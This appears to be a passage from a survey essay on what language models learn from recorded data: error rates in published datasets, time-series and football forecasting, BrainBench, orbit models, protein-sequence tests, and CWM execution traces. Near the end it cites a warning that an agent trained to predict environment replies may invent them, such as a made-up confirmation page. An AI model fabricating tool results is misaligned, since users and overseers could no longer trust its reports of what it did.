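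Microsoft Excel's default settings corrupt some gene names, turning SEPT2, for example, into the date 2 September. Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene Name Errors Are Widespread in the Scientific Literature*, found such errors in about a fifth of papers with gene lists in Excel files. A follow-up by Abeysooriya and colleagues (2021), *Gene Name Errors: Lessons Not Learned*, found them in 31% of more than 11,000 papers. By then, the committee that names human genes had started renaming the genes that Excel mistook for dates.

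Psychologists have found similar problems in published statistics. Brown and Heathers (2017), in *The GRIM Test*, checked whether reported averages of whole numbers were mathematically possible. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. Of the 71 papers they could test, about half contained at least one impossible average.

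Nuijten and colleagues (2016) used the program statcheck to recalculate more than 250,000 p-values from psychology journals. (A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect.) Half of the papers had at least one p-value that didn't match the other numbers reported with it. In one in eight papers, the mismatch might have changed the conclusion. These serious errors were more common among results reported as significant, which suggests that researchers' hopes sometimes affected the numbers they reported.

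All these rates make the problem look worse than it is for a model in training, because they count papers with at least one error. A gene list may have thousands of correct names and two wrong ones. Random errors also partly cancel out over many records, but Excel's errors follow a rule, like the consistent errors in Krestnikov's experiment, so they don't cancel out.

### Invented numbers

Some numbers that look like records do not come from any measurement. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) combined several surveys and found that about 2% of scientists admitted they had fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once. The true figure is probably higher, since not everyone will admit to it.

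People also make up data to protect privacy. Hulsebos and colleagues replaced names, addresses, birth dates and other personal details in their tables with invented ones, which affected 0.3% of the columns. A model trained on those columns would learn something about the program that generated the fake values, but nothing about the people in the original tables.

Program outputs can also be authored text, because a programmer who writes a tutorial may type the output they expect instead of running the code. The typed version looks exactly like real output. Python has a standard tool, doctest, that runs the examples in a program's documentation and checks that the results shown there are still right, but programmers don't have to use it.

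Rerunning a notebook's code often doesn't reproduce its recorded output. In *A Large-Scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, Pimentel and colleagues (2019) tried to rerun hundreds of thousands of notebooks from GitHub. Only 24% ran without an error, and only 4% gave the same results as before. Most of the original outputs were probably genuine, but they depended on things the notebook didn't contain, such as a data file, an older version of a library, or the order in which the programmer had run the cells. Part of the output is therefore unpredictable to a model given only the notebook, although it would follow from the code if those things were included.

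Language models make it much easier to produce invented numbers. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite used an automatic detector to estimate that AI was writing about half of the new English-language articles in its sample from Common Crawl. Such detectors make mistakes, and a good deal of AI-written text copies real figures. But a model can also write a plausible table of results for an experiment that never took place. Readers can't distinguish real results from invented ones by the digits alone, which is one reason to consider tagging training data by source.

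### Accurate numbers from a biased sample

Even if every published number were accurate, researchers would still have chosen which results to publish. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) followed 221 social science experiments run through the same research programme. Experiments with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than those that found no effect. Researchers had never written up most of the unpublished experiments that found no effect.

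For example, suppose a treatment raises test scores by 0.2 standard deviations. Many teams test it, each with 50 treated people and 50 controls, so their estimates vary around 0.2 with a standard error of 0.2. Each team publishes only if its estimate is significantly above zero, which here means above 0.39. About 17% of the teams will publish, and their estimates will average 0.50, so the published record will put the effect at two and a half times its true size.

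Every number in those papers is a real measurement, but a model that learns from them will still end up at 0.50. More papers won't help, because they will go through the same selection. Recorded text can correct a false belief only if that belief doesn't determine which records get into the corpus.

The published tables may still contain signs of publication bias. Large studies have small standard errors, so they can reach significance with estimates near 0.2, while small studies need much larger estimates. Statisticians look for this pattern when they combine results, and a model that predicts tables well could learn it too. It would then predict smaller effects for larger studies, even if its training data included no text about publication bias.

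### Theory and measurement

Some philosophers would object to the idea that instruments, not beliefs, fix measurements. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, Pierre Duhem (1906) described a laboratory visitor who sees a man watching a spot of light move along a scale. The man says he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. Inferring the resistance from the spot of light requires accepting a good deal of physics, so what counts as a measurement of resistance depends on a theory that people believe.

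The same is true of more ordinary statistics. The official US unemployment figure leaves out most people who haven't looked for work in the past four weeks. A different definition would give a different number for the same population.

The usual reply is that theory determines what people measure but not the result. Statisticians decide who counts as unemployed, for example, but not how many people meet that definition. Similarly, in 1887 Michelson and Morley looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the ether, a substance that most physicists believed carried light. The theory predicted a shift of 0.4 of the width of a light fringe. They observed a shift less than a twentieth of that and published it.

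This reply seems right to me about individual readings, but it is too strong as a claim about the whole process of measurement.

Experimenters also decide when to stop looking for mistakes. In a 1974 speech, the physicist Richard Feynman said that Robert Millikan's value for the charge of the electron was slightly too low, and that later measurements rose gradually instead of jumping to the correct value. According to Feynman, physicists who got a number far above Millikan's looked for a reason it might be wrong, and those who got a number close to his didn't look as hard. Their beliefs therefore affected which readings were kept, even though they didn't set any single reading.

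What a model learns from tables also depends on the definitions used to compile them. A model trained on unemployment tables will learn about unemployment as the statisticians define it, and it may need authored text to learn that definition.

### Storms in the newspaper and calm days in the log

Prose also has a selection problem, because people mostly write about what is unusual. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, found that "murdered" appeared about four times as often as "breathed" in a very large collection of web text. Word frequencies therefore can't be read literally as measures of how often events happen.

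A log kept at fixed intervals doesn't overrepresent unusual events. Suppose a town has 10 stormy days a year, and the local newspaper writes one weather story on every stormy day but on only one calm day in 20. It will publish about 28 weather stories a year, 36% of them about storms. The weather station writes 24 lines every day, so 2.7% of its lines come from stormy days. A model could learn the true frequency of storms by counting log entries, but to learn it from the newspaper, it would also need the fraction of calm days the paper skips.

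Logs can miss unusual events too. A storm may cut off a weather station's power, and then a newspaper may have the only account of the storm.

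## What models learn from measurements, experimental results and sports scores

Web corpora mix records with so much prose that it is hard to tell whether a model learned a particular fact from the records or the prose. One solution is to train a model only on records.

### The efficiency of Google's computing clusters

Google runs its jobs on large clusters of machines, and a program called Borg assigns the jobs to machines. Engineers want to know in advance how much useful work an assignment will produce, measured in millions of instructions per second per unit of computing resource. In *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025), Akhauri, Lewandowski and colleagues trained a small language model to predict this number from a text description of the cluster.

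The description gives the cluster's name and location, the time, the scheduler's settings, the hardware, the heaviest users and a list of how particular jobs ran on particular machines. The list alone averages 268,000 characters, but the model's input was limited to about 2,000 tokens, so most of the list was left out. The model outputs a single number as five tokens: a sign, three digits and a power of ten. For example, 72.5 is a plus sign, 7, 2, 5 and a token for "times 10⁻¹". Akhauri and colleagues applied the ordinary next-token loss only to the answer, whereas pretraining would also have applied it to every token of the description.

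The correct answers came from a simulator, not directly from the machines, and no engineer knew them in advance. The simulator takes between 1 and 18 hours to load a snapshot of a real cluster, run the scheduler and calculate the efficiency. Each answer therefore depends partly on contingent facts, such as the cluster's load that day, and partly on a computation.

The model had 60 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and started from random values with no prior training on English. Akhauri and colleagues trained it on about a million examples and tested it on new examples from the cluster whose efficiency varied most. The rank correlation between its predictions and the true values was 0.86, where 1 means a perfect ordering. Across all the clusters, the average correlation was 0.9 and the best was 0.99. The model's squared error was about 100 times lower than the theoretical minimum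 for any method that uses only the scheduler's settings.

The model's distance from the noise floor is harder to determine. For squared error, the floor is the variance of the outcome among cases that look identical to the predictor. Akhauri and colleagues could estimate this for the scheduler's settings, because many cases share the same settings but have different outcomes. But every full description is unique, which leaves no identical cases to compare. In one cluster the model explained almost all the variance, so it must have been near the floor there. In the noisier clusters, nobody knows how much of the remaining error a better model could remove.

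Most of these test cases came from the same clusters and months as the training cases, which made them easier. The model needed further training to do about as well on a new cluster, but 512 examples were enough.

The model had almost nothing but records to learn from, so this is a clear case of a model learning something from them that no person had worked out. Engineers did, however, choose the settings and name the jobs. The result is weaker evidence about pretraining, because the model saw a million examples of one quantity, far more than a web corpus contains on most subjects. Akhauri and colleagues also found that a decoder-only design, which most chatbots use, did substantially worse than their own, which has a separate component for reading the input.

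### Continuing a series of numbers

General language models can also predict measurements that they have never trained on. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver and colleagues (2023) wrote series such as electricity demand as strings of digits and had GPT-3 and other models continue them. They put spaces between the digits so that GPT-3 would treat each one as a separate token, then sampled many continuations and took the median. On several standard collections, the forecasts were about as accurate as those from methods built for the task. The models also did well on series recorded after their training data ended, so memorization can't fully explain their accuracy.

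Gruver and colleagues suggested that language models tend to produce simple, repetitive continuations, and that many real time series repeat daily or yearly. If so, a model can do well with very little information about electricity. The relevant measurements are in the prompt, so the test mostly shows that the model can find a pattern there. It doesn't show that pretraining taught the model anything about a particular power grid.

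Later work cast doubt on how much the language training helps. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) took three forecasting systems built around a language model and removed that model or replaced it with a much simpler component. The forecasts were usually as good as before, and often better. These systems had received extra training on the series, so the result doesn't directly contradict Gruver and colleagues, who used none. Experiments with Amazon's forecasting model Chronos (2024), a language-model architecture trained on numerical series, gave a similar result. Starting from a model already trained on English text gave no advantage over starting from random values.

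*Can Slow-thinking LLMs Reason Over Time?* (2025) described prompting a general model as cheaper and more flexible than training one on the time series, but possibly less accurate, especially on specialised tasks. Much of the work on general-purpose forecasting has moved to models such as Chronos and Google's TimesFM, which train on large collections of time series instead of prose. Their success is further evidence that models can learn useful regularities by predicting records, but it doesn't show how much a language model learns from the few series in its corpus.

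### Football results

A model trained on a table of football results mainly learns how often each result occurs and which teams are strong. In real leagues, home teams win roughly 45% of matches, and draws and away wins each make up a little over a quarter. A model that predicts from these rates alone has an average loss of about 1.54 bits per match, compared with 1.58 bits for a model that gives each result a probability of one third. Using the base rates therefore reduces the loss by only about 0.04 bits per match, but a model can still learn them from thousands of matches, as with home advantage in the earlier example.

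Team strength predicts results better than home advantage does. The organisers of the 2017 Soccer Prediction Challenge gave contestants more than 200,000 past results from leagues around the world and asked them to predict 206 matches that had not yet been played. Hubáček, Šourek and Železný won with a program that calculated ratings for each team from past scores. It picked the correct result about 52% of the time, compared with about 45% for always picking the home team, so even a good method with a huge table of scores gets nearly half its picks wrong.

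The winning program was not a language model, but researchers could run the same test on one by giving it fixtures from after its training data ended and comparing its probabilities with the results and with bookmakers' odds. Base rates would be the fairest part of the test, because they change slowly while teams buy and sell players every year. But even base rates can shift. Home advantage shrank in 2020, when many leagues played in empty stadiums, and a table ending in 2019 would not have shown that change.

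A model could give a correct base rate without having learned it from tables. Many articles state how often home teams win, for example, so the model may have read that figure. A better test would use a rate that can be calculated from raw results in the corpus but that no sentence there states, such as how often teams from one small league win away on a Tuesday after a defeat.

### Choosing between two abstracts

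The same problem is harder with the results of scientific experiments, because papers surround their measurements with explanation. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainBench, a test built from recent abstracts in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each item has two versions of an abstract with the same background and method. One gives the real finding and the other a plausible false one, for example that activity in a brain region fell when it rose.

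Neuroscientists read both versions and chose the one they thought was real. For the models, Luo and colleagues measured the perplexity of each version, which is how improbable the text is according to the model, and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. The models were right about 81% of the time and the neuroscientists about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model was more likely to be right when its two perplexities were far apart. A model that Luo and colleagues had trained further on neuroscience papers did slightly better.

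The models might rate the false version as less likely because papers rarely report findings like it. A model that had learned only what neuroscientists usually publish would pass the test whenever the new paper fitted the usual pattern, so passing doesn't show that the models know more than neuroscientists about how brains work.

The background sentences may also have helped the models. Researchers write them after they know the result, and an introduction often prepares the reader for it. The models did much worse when Luo and colleagues removed the background and method and left only the sentences with the findings. So the models did combine the finding with its context, but some of that context may have revealed the answer.

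*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) tested models trained on neuroscience papers with the text reversed, and they also did very well on BrainBench. It is hard to see how such a model could follow a scientific argument from method to result, but it could still learn that a certain drug tends to appear with lower activity in a certain region, which is knowledge of a sort. Luo, Sun and Love (2024) also trained a small model from scratch on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience writing, and it matched the experts. The associations that help on BrainBench are therefore fairly easy to learn from the literature.

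Separating a model's knowledge of the world from its knowledge of the literature requires results that did not depend on journal publication. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans, most of them from a research programme that archives its data whether or not the results are published. GPT-4 predicted how people would respond in each condition, and its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, rising to 0.90 for unpublished experiments.

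So publication bias can't be the whole explanation, at least for this kind of experiment. But the outcomes were people's answers to questions, and the internet contains many people's opinions, so GPT-4 may have learned to predict these experiments almost entirely from authored text.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict which of two ideas for an AI method would score higher on a set of benchmarks. The 1,585 test pairs came from papers published after the training cutoff of the main model, GPT-4.1. Leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing. Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs with known outcomes and let it search past papers, and it got 77% right. In one field where they also tested human experts, the model got 64% right and the experts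 49%.

The rise in accuracy from chance to 77% suggests that the model learned something from recorded outcomes that it hadn't learned from papers in pretraining. Alternatively, it may have already learned the relevant facts, and the extra training only helped it use them. Its accuracy on unpublished ideas was 64%, so some of the 77% may reflect patterns in what gets published. These models are now old, and newer ones may not need the extra training.

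### Accurate orbits and the wrong law of gravity

Even when a model predicts measurements almost perfectly, it may not have learned the law that produced them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by simulating planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws. They turned the positions into text-like sequences, with one solar system per sequence, then trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the next token. The training set had 10 million sequences and 20 billion tokens.

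In new solar systems, the model's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions (R² above 0.9999). The model could also generate long stretches of orbit accurately.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model had learned anything like Newtonian mechanics by training it further on 100 small datasets of simple functions of masses, positions and velocities. They reasoned that a model which already represents these quantities should easily learn such functions. They then looked at how the model extended each dataset to new cases. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different physical states and different answers for orbits in very similar ones.

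They also trained it to predict the force on each planet. In Newton's law this is

F = G·m₁·m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The model saw 1% of the true forces in our own solar system and predicted the rest badly. After further training on 10,000 solar systems, Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions. They did this for five samples of simulated galaxies and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)). When they gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities as inputs, the same procedure recovered the correct law every time.

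This failure may be partly due to the task, which left out the planets' masses. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, but the force on it does. Two planets with very different masses can therefore follow almost the same orbit, and a model given only orbits can't determine which planet is under the stronger force. The comparison model was given the masses, so it didn't have this problem. But the missing masses can't explain the whole failure, because three of the five formulas also left out distance, which can be calculated from the positions.

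Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how the data and model were set up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins about two million kilometres wide and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for two neighbouring bins were no more related than any other two, so the model had to learn from examples that they were close together. It learned this only roughly. A straight line fitted to the model's internal values for the tokens recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86. Without accurate distances, the model had little chance of representing the force.

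In small experiments on simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that doubling the number of coordinate bins made the model's internal map about 2.5 times worse, while doubling the training data made it about 2.2 times better. Giving the model coordinates as continuous numbers avoids the problem with bins, but small errors then build up as it predicts one position after another. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced this build-up, and the continuous version then beat the binned version at every amount of data tested.

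The most interesting change was to the amount of history the model could see. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + a·Δt²,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. A model that sees only the last two positions needs to work out something like a to predict the next one. A model with a long history has an easier option, which is to fit an ellipse to the earlier points and continue along it. Liu and colleagues found this difference inside their models. Those with a long history represented the ellipse, as in Kepler's description of orbits, and those with a short history represented the force, as in Newton's.

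Both methods predict the orbit well, so minimizing the loss barely favors Newton's. Language models usually have a long history available, which on this evidence would push them toward fitting curves. Curve-fitting can still find something true, as when Kepler discovered from tables of observations that planets move in ellipses. But you can't work out from the ellipse alone what force acts on a planet or how a falling apple moves.

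Liu and colleagues used a cleaner set of orbits, all around a sun of the same mass, and they knew which law they were looking for. Someone studying a new phenomenon wouldn't know in advance whether the next measurement depends on the last two or the last two hundred. Real training data also includes physics textbooks, so a language model can learn Newton's law by reading it. That makes the model more useful, but it's then harder to show that it learned anything from records.

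### Proteins designed by general-purpose models

Biologists write a protein, which is a chain of amino acids, as a string of letters, usually after a machine has read the DNA that codes for it. In May 2026, the research organisation Biohub released ESMC, a model trained on about 2.8 billion of these sequences. Its designers expected the model to learn to represent how proteins fold and interact from prediction alone. Researchers then used a program built on ESMC to design proteins that bind to five targets important in cancer and immunology.

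General-purpose models have started to do similar work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its models could design protein shapes and sequences using reasoning and ordinary code. A partner company, Onava, made the proteins and tested them. According to the Japanese news site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 35 of 322 small proteins bound to their targets, or 10.9%. Success varied a lot by target:

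| Target protein | Designs that bound |
|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 |
| VEGF-A | 8 |
| PD-L1 | 5 |
| IL-7Rα | 3 |
| TrkA | 1 |

*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares this with the 19% success rate reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. The comparison is rough, because the success rate depends on the targets and on how researchers choose which designs to make. In a second round of tests, 128 of 182 redesigned sequences for the binding loops of small antibodies still bound, as did 179 of 272 for fragments of antibodies used as medicines. Redesign is easier because it starts from a protein that already works.

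らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that, judging by what its models write as they work, they seem to combine mathematics with knowledge of the natural sciences when they design proteins. 凤凰网 reports that, for IL-7Rα, the model first proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore suitable shapes and amino acids. This looks more like applying textbook knowledge than completing a familiar sequence. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect everything that affects its answer, and OpenAI acknowledges that memorisation may have influenced some of the benchmarks.

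The laboratory results don't show what pretraining on records contributed. The developers of GPT-6.2, which designed the small proteins, pretrained it on an unpublished corpus, trained it further in other ways, and let it reason at length and run code. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences for its shapes and helped choose which designs to test, so protein records influenced the outcome even if GPT-6.2 had never seen any. To measure the effect of the records, researchers would need two models that differed only in whether their pretraining data included protein sequences. Comparing GPT-6.2 with an older model doesn't help, because too many other things changed between them.

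The same difficulty affects Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, published in August 2026. It reports that two Claude models designed successful binders for 14 of 15 targets, with 22% to 35% of individual designs binding. These rates are higher than OpenAI's, but the targets were different, so the comparison is weak evidence about the two companies' training data.

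### Predicting proteins that nobody has written about

Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, tested more directly whether a model had learned from sequences or from writing about proteins. The sequences of famous proteins appear in many papers, so Tu instead chose 668 proteins from bacteria and similar organisms called archaea, all from families whose function is unknown. No family had more than three papers about it, and no protein had a very close relative in the main public database.

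Tu gave each model the start of a protein and asked it to continue, scoring only the next amino acid. He then repeated the test with the amino acids shuffled. Shuffling keeps the same mix of amino acids, so any difference in accuracy comes from knowledge of their order.

Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on real proteins and 9% on shuffled ones, a difference of 45 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 had a difference of 27 points. The difference was less than 3 points for all the GPT, Gemini and open-weight models, even when Tu let some of them continue the raw text instead of answering a question. The best open model trained on sequences alone, ProGen3-3B, had a difference of 32.5 points, so Fable 5.2 had learned more about these proteins than a model built for proteins.

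Tu infers from the behavior of the latest Claude models that they trained on large numbers of protein sequences. Other evidence supports this. The Claude models did better on families with more known sequences, as protein-only models do, and they could predict proteins even in families with no papers, which prose about proteins could hardly have taught them. The results also make it less likely that GPT-6.2 designed its binders from a detailed memory of sequences, since it showed no sign of such a memory in Tu's test.

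A model can predict what comes next in a sequence without knowing why. Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that leading models predict a protein's shape mostly by recalling what they have seen, not by working out how the chain would fold. If that's right, these models resemble the orbit model, which predicted positions accurately without learning the force.

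But recall of specific proteins can't explain all of Tu's results. With Leo Tianlai Chen, Tu also tested 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training data ended. None had an earlier known relative that matched it at half or more of its positions, yet the latest Claude models predicted them. The models must have learned regularities that extend to new proteins. Biologists already have programs that detect some of these regularities, but nobody who contributed to the training data could have told the models what these sequences would be.

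## What models learn from program outputs and execution traces

A program's output follows from its code and input, unlike the protein sequences in Tu's tests, which a machine had to read because nothing already written down determined them. Running the program therefore provides no new observation of the world, but it can reveal something that nobody had worked out or that the programmer had got wrong.

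Consider this short Python function:

```
def f(start, steps):
    total = start
    for k in range(steps):
        total = total + total * k
    return total
```

The loop runs its indented line once for each value that range(steps) produces. A programmer who believes that range(3) counts 1, 2, 3 will expect f(1, 3) to return 24. Python counts from zero, so the interpreter (the program that runs Python code) returns 6. A model's best prediction is therefore 24 if the programmer is writing the expected answer in a comment, and 6 if they are pasting the printed output.

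Outputs like this contain almost no noise, whereas a single football result can be misleading because of luck. The exceptions are outputs from programs that use random numbers, the clock or files the model can't see, which is also why many notebook outputs can't be reproduced.

### Code without its outputs

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a model can't learn meaning from text alone, and they use code as one example. They treat the meaning of a Java program as the function that maps its inputs to its outputs. They imagine training a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs, and then asking it to run a program. They admit that this seems unfair, but argue that it seems unfair because the training data lacks information about how to execute the code.

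Bender and Koller concede that real code on GitHub includes some pairs of inputs and outputs. Programmers write unit tests, which are short checks such as "assert f(1, 3) == 6" that fail if the statement is false. A learner could conceivably work out the meaning of Java from these pairs. But Bender and Koller add that its developer would first have to equip it to identify and interpret tests, so the learner would have "partial grounding" as well as text.

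A test assertion mixes authored and recorded text. The programmer often writes the expected value from memory or belief, then runs the test and corrects the code or the value if the test fails. By the time the test reaches GitHub, someone has usually checked the value by running the code.

The condition about equipment seems too strict for next-token prediction. A model that can compute f(1, 3) will have a lower loss at the 6, with or without training data that explains what a test is. The harder problem is that a test gives only the final value, so the model has to discover every intermediate step.

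### A training set of running programs

Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025), in *CWM*, tried to solve this problem by recording the steps. Their model, Code World Model or CWM, has 32 billion parameters. It learned partly from execution traces, which list each line that a program runs and the values of its variables at that point. This is the trace of f(1, 3), with the format simplified:

| Line about to run | Variables that have changed |
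|---|---|
| def f(start, steps) | start = 1, steps = 3 |
| total = start | none |
| for k in range(steps) | total = 1 |
| total = total + total * k | k = 0 |
| for k in range(steps) | none |
| total = total + total * k | k = 1 |
| for k in range(steps) | total = 2 |
| total = total + total * k | k = 2 |
| for k in range(steps) | total = 6 |
| return total | none |

The trace ends with the returned value, 6. The Meta team calls the variables an observation and the line of code an action. The source code comes first, and the model then predicts both the observations and the actions token by token.

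The trace splits one hard prediction into many easy ones. To write 6 immediately after the call, a model has to carry out the whole loop internally. In the trace, it computes only one step at a time, such as 2 + 2 × 2, from numbers already in the text. Similarly, the cellular-automaton models of Finzi and colleagues could predict a few updates of rule 30 but not 48.

The team collected Python functions from online sources and ran them on automatically generated inputs, some of them produced by Llama 3, an earlier Meta model. They traced more than 120 million functions this way. Nobody had worked out what most of these functions would return for these inputs, so the traces contain an enormous number of facts that no author knew, though nearly all of them are trivial.

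They also traced Llama 3's solutions to programming contest problems and deliberately kept some that were wrong. The trace of a wrong solution still accurately records what the code does.

A second dataset came from agents, which are language models that act by issuing commands. The team gave agents real or artificial bugs in 3,150 software projects and recorded three million sessions in which they edited files and ran tests. The team kept the failed sessions because they also show how the computer responds. CWM learned to predict both the agents' commands and the computer's outputs, but the team excluded a random half of the outputs from the training loss because the outputs were not very diverse.

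CWM trained on 8 trillion tokens of ordinary text and code, then on another 5 trillion that included this new material. Data made for the project supplied 30% of the second stage, or about 1.5 trillion tokens counting repeats. That share is far larger than the few percent of recorded text in a typical corpus, but not all of it is recorded text, because the agent sessions also include commands and reasoning that a model wrote.

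### What the traces changed

The team trained smaller models with 8 billion parameters to find out what each dataset contributed. The models shared the same first 6 trillion tokens and differed only in the last trillion. The first two columns of scores below come from CruxEval, a benchmark of 800 short Python functions. A model must predict a function's output from its input, or find an input that gives a stated output. The last column is the percentage of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

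| Data added in the last trillion tokens | Output prediction | Input prediction | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 45.4 | 44.1 | 14.6 |
| Proposed code changes from GitHub | 44.6 | 45.8 | 18.6 |
| Code changes and traces | 73.9 | 51.5 | 18.4 |
| Code changes, traces and agent sessions | 74.5 | 54.8 | 22.1 |

Adding traces raised output prediction accuracy on CruxEval by 29 percentage points. This is strong evidence that models learn from recorded text, because the comparison changes little else. CruxEval uses short functions much like the traced ones, so the model improved at the task it had trained on. The traces didn't improve bug fixing at all, though that task ought to depend on knowing what code does. Only the agent sessions, which look much more like bug fixing, raised the bug-fixing score.

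The model trained without traces still predicted 45% of outputs correctly, so it had learned a good deal from ordinary code and prose about how programs run. Training on traces greatly improved this knowledge.

According to *CWM*, the full-size model correctly predicted 66.6% of CruxEval outputs when it answered immediately and 87.7% when it first wrote out the whole trace. It did best, at 94.3%, when it reasoned in ordinary language, but this took 1,164 tokens on average, compared with 497 for a trace.

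Before reinforcement learning, traces scored higher than step-by-step reasoning, at 87.3% against 83.3%. During reinforcement learning, the model practised programming and mathematics problems and got rewards for correct answers. This raised the score for reasoning by 11 points and barely changed the score for traces.

An execution trace can show that a program stopped, but no finite trace can show that a program will run forever. The Meta team tested CWM on 230 small programs, half of which never stop on some input. CWM correctly judged whether a program always stops 94% of the time with reasoning and 37% without. Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size from Alibaba, also scored 94% with reasoning. Models can therefore use reasoning to find some facts that follow from a program's code when there is no record to learn from, at least for small programs.

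### Strings and long runs

CWM's mistakes fall into a few groups. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) reports that CWM reached 85.0% accuracy on CruxEval when writing traces, slightly below Meta's figure. Strings (pieces of text in a program) made up 46% of the correct outputs but 73% of the wrong answers.

To check whether strings were the problem, Rahmani tested programs that apply several simple functions in a row. With numbers, lists and five other kinds of data, CWM was right every time with five functions, although there were only ten programs of each kind. With strings, its accuracy fell from 75% for two functions to 25% for five. CWM got individual string functions right 95% of the time, so if its mistakes were independent, its accuracy for five would have been about 79%.

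Rahmani attributes this failure to tokenization. The characters "-." alone form a single token, but the tokenizer doesn't produce that token when it splits up "a-.-.b". A model that has to divide the longer string at the last "-." therefore has no matching token in its input. Python works with characters, so this problem doesn't arise. If this explanation is right, training on more traces may not help much unless developers also change how models process text.

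Traces of long loops can exceed the model's token limit before they reach an answer, and CWM can go wrong even when a trace fits. Rahmani tested it on programs that rearrange the values of five variables up to 128 times, and its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 rearrangements. Usually its first mistake was to write a rearrangement that the program didn't contain at that point, rather than to get the values wrong, and everything after that was wrong too. But CWM had learned what each line does. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, it still had the right values after 128 steps in 90% of cases.

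### Skipping ahead and running backwards

Programmers usually use a debugger, which pauses a program at a chosen line and shows the variables there, instead of reading the program's whole trace. In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate a debugger. They rearranged Meta's existing traces into sequences of debugger commands, such as "run to this line" or "step over this function call", each followed by the resulting variables. The model has to predict those variables without writing out the steps in between.

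After 50 billion tokens of this data, CWM could predict a function's return value directly on CruxEval with 77.9% accuracy, up from 58.1% for the original model. When the command named the line to stop at, accuracy was 83.2%. Accuracy fell as the model skipped more of the program, as one would expect if it can do only a limited amount of computation per token.

Beck and colleagues also reversed the traces, so that models learned to predict a function's inputs from its output, which Python itself can't do. Different inputs often give the same output, as when many pairs of numbers have the same sum, so they counted an input as correct if running the function on it gave the right output. The adapted CWM succeeded 66.5% of the time. The original traces contained the same information, but training on them from left to right would have done little to teach a model this skill.

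They also trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model from scratch on 150 billion tokens of debugger data alone. It predicted 57.7% of CruxEval outputs and 53.6% of inputs. This comes close to a real version of Bender and Koller's thought experiment, but with the inputs and outputs that theirs left out. The model learned much of what Python code does from source code and records of it running, with almost no English explanation. Bender and Koller could reply that the special markers for variables, lines and return values are the kind of equipment they had in mind.

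By late 2026, predicting the output of short functions was close to a solved problem. In 2025, CWM scored 94.3% on CruxEval, missing fewer than 50 of its 800 functions. Leading models have improved a great deal since, so the best score today is probably higher. These scores are little evidence of how well models predict what long programs or large projects will do. For those, an agent can usually run the code instead of predicting the result, and each run produces new recorded text.

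### Leaving the computer's replies out of the loss

An agent's session alternates between text the model writes and text it gets back, such as an error message, a list of files or a web page. This returned text is in the model's context, so it affects what the model does next. But during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, developers usually apply the loss only to the tokens the model wrote, so the model isn't trained to predict the text it gets back. This is called loss masking.

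*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models after pretraining, treats it as essential to mask the replies a model receives from its environment, so that the model isn't trained to predict them. It warns that a model trained to predict these replies will learn to invent them, for example by making up a confirmation page instead of submitting the form and reading the real one.

Some experiments support masking. *Search-R1* (2025) trained models to use a search engine and found that training was more stable, and the results better, when the loss left out the retrieved text. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), where a language model stands in for the search engine, the average score on question-answering tests was 36.1 with masking and 34.5 without. But search results are mostly authored text, or an imitation of it, so predicting them means predicting what somebody wrote about a subject, which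 may do little to help an agent search. The output of a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) depends much more directly on what the agent has just done.

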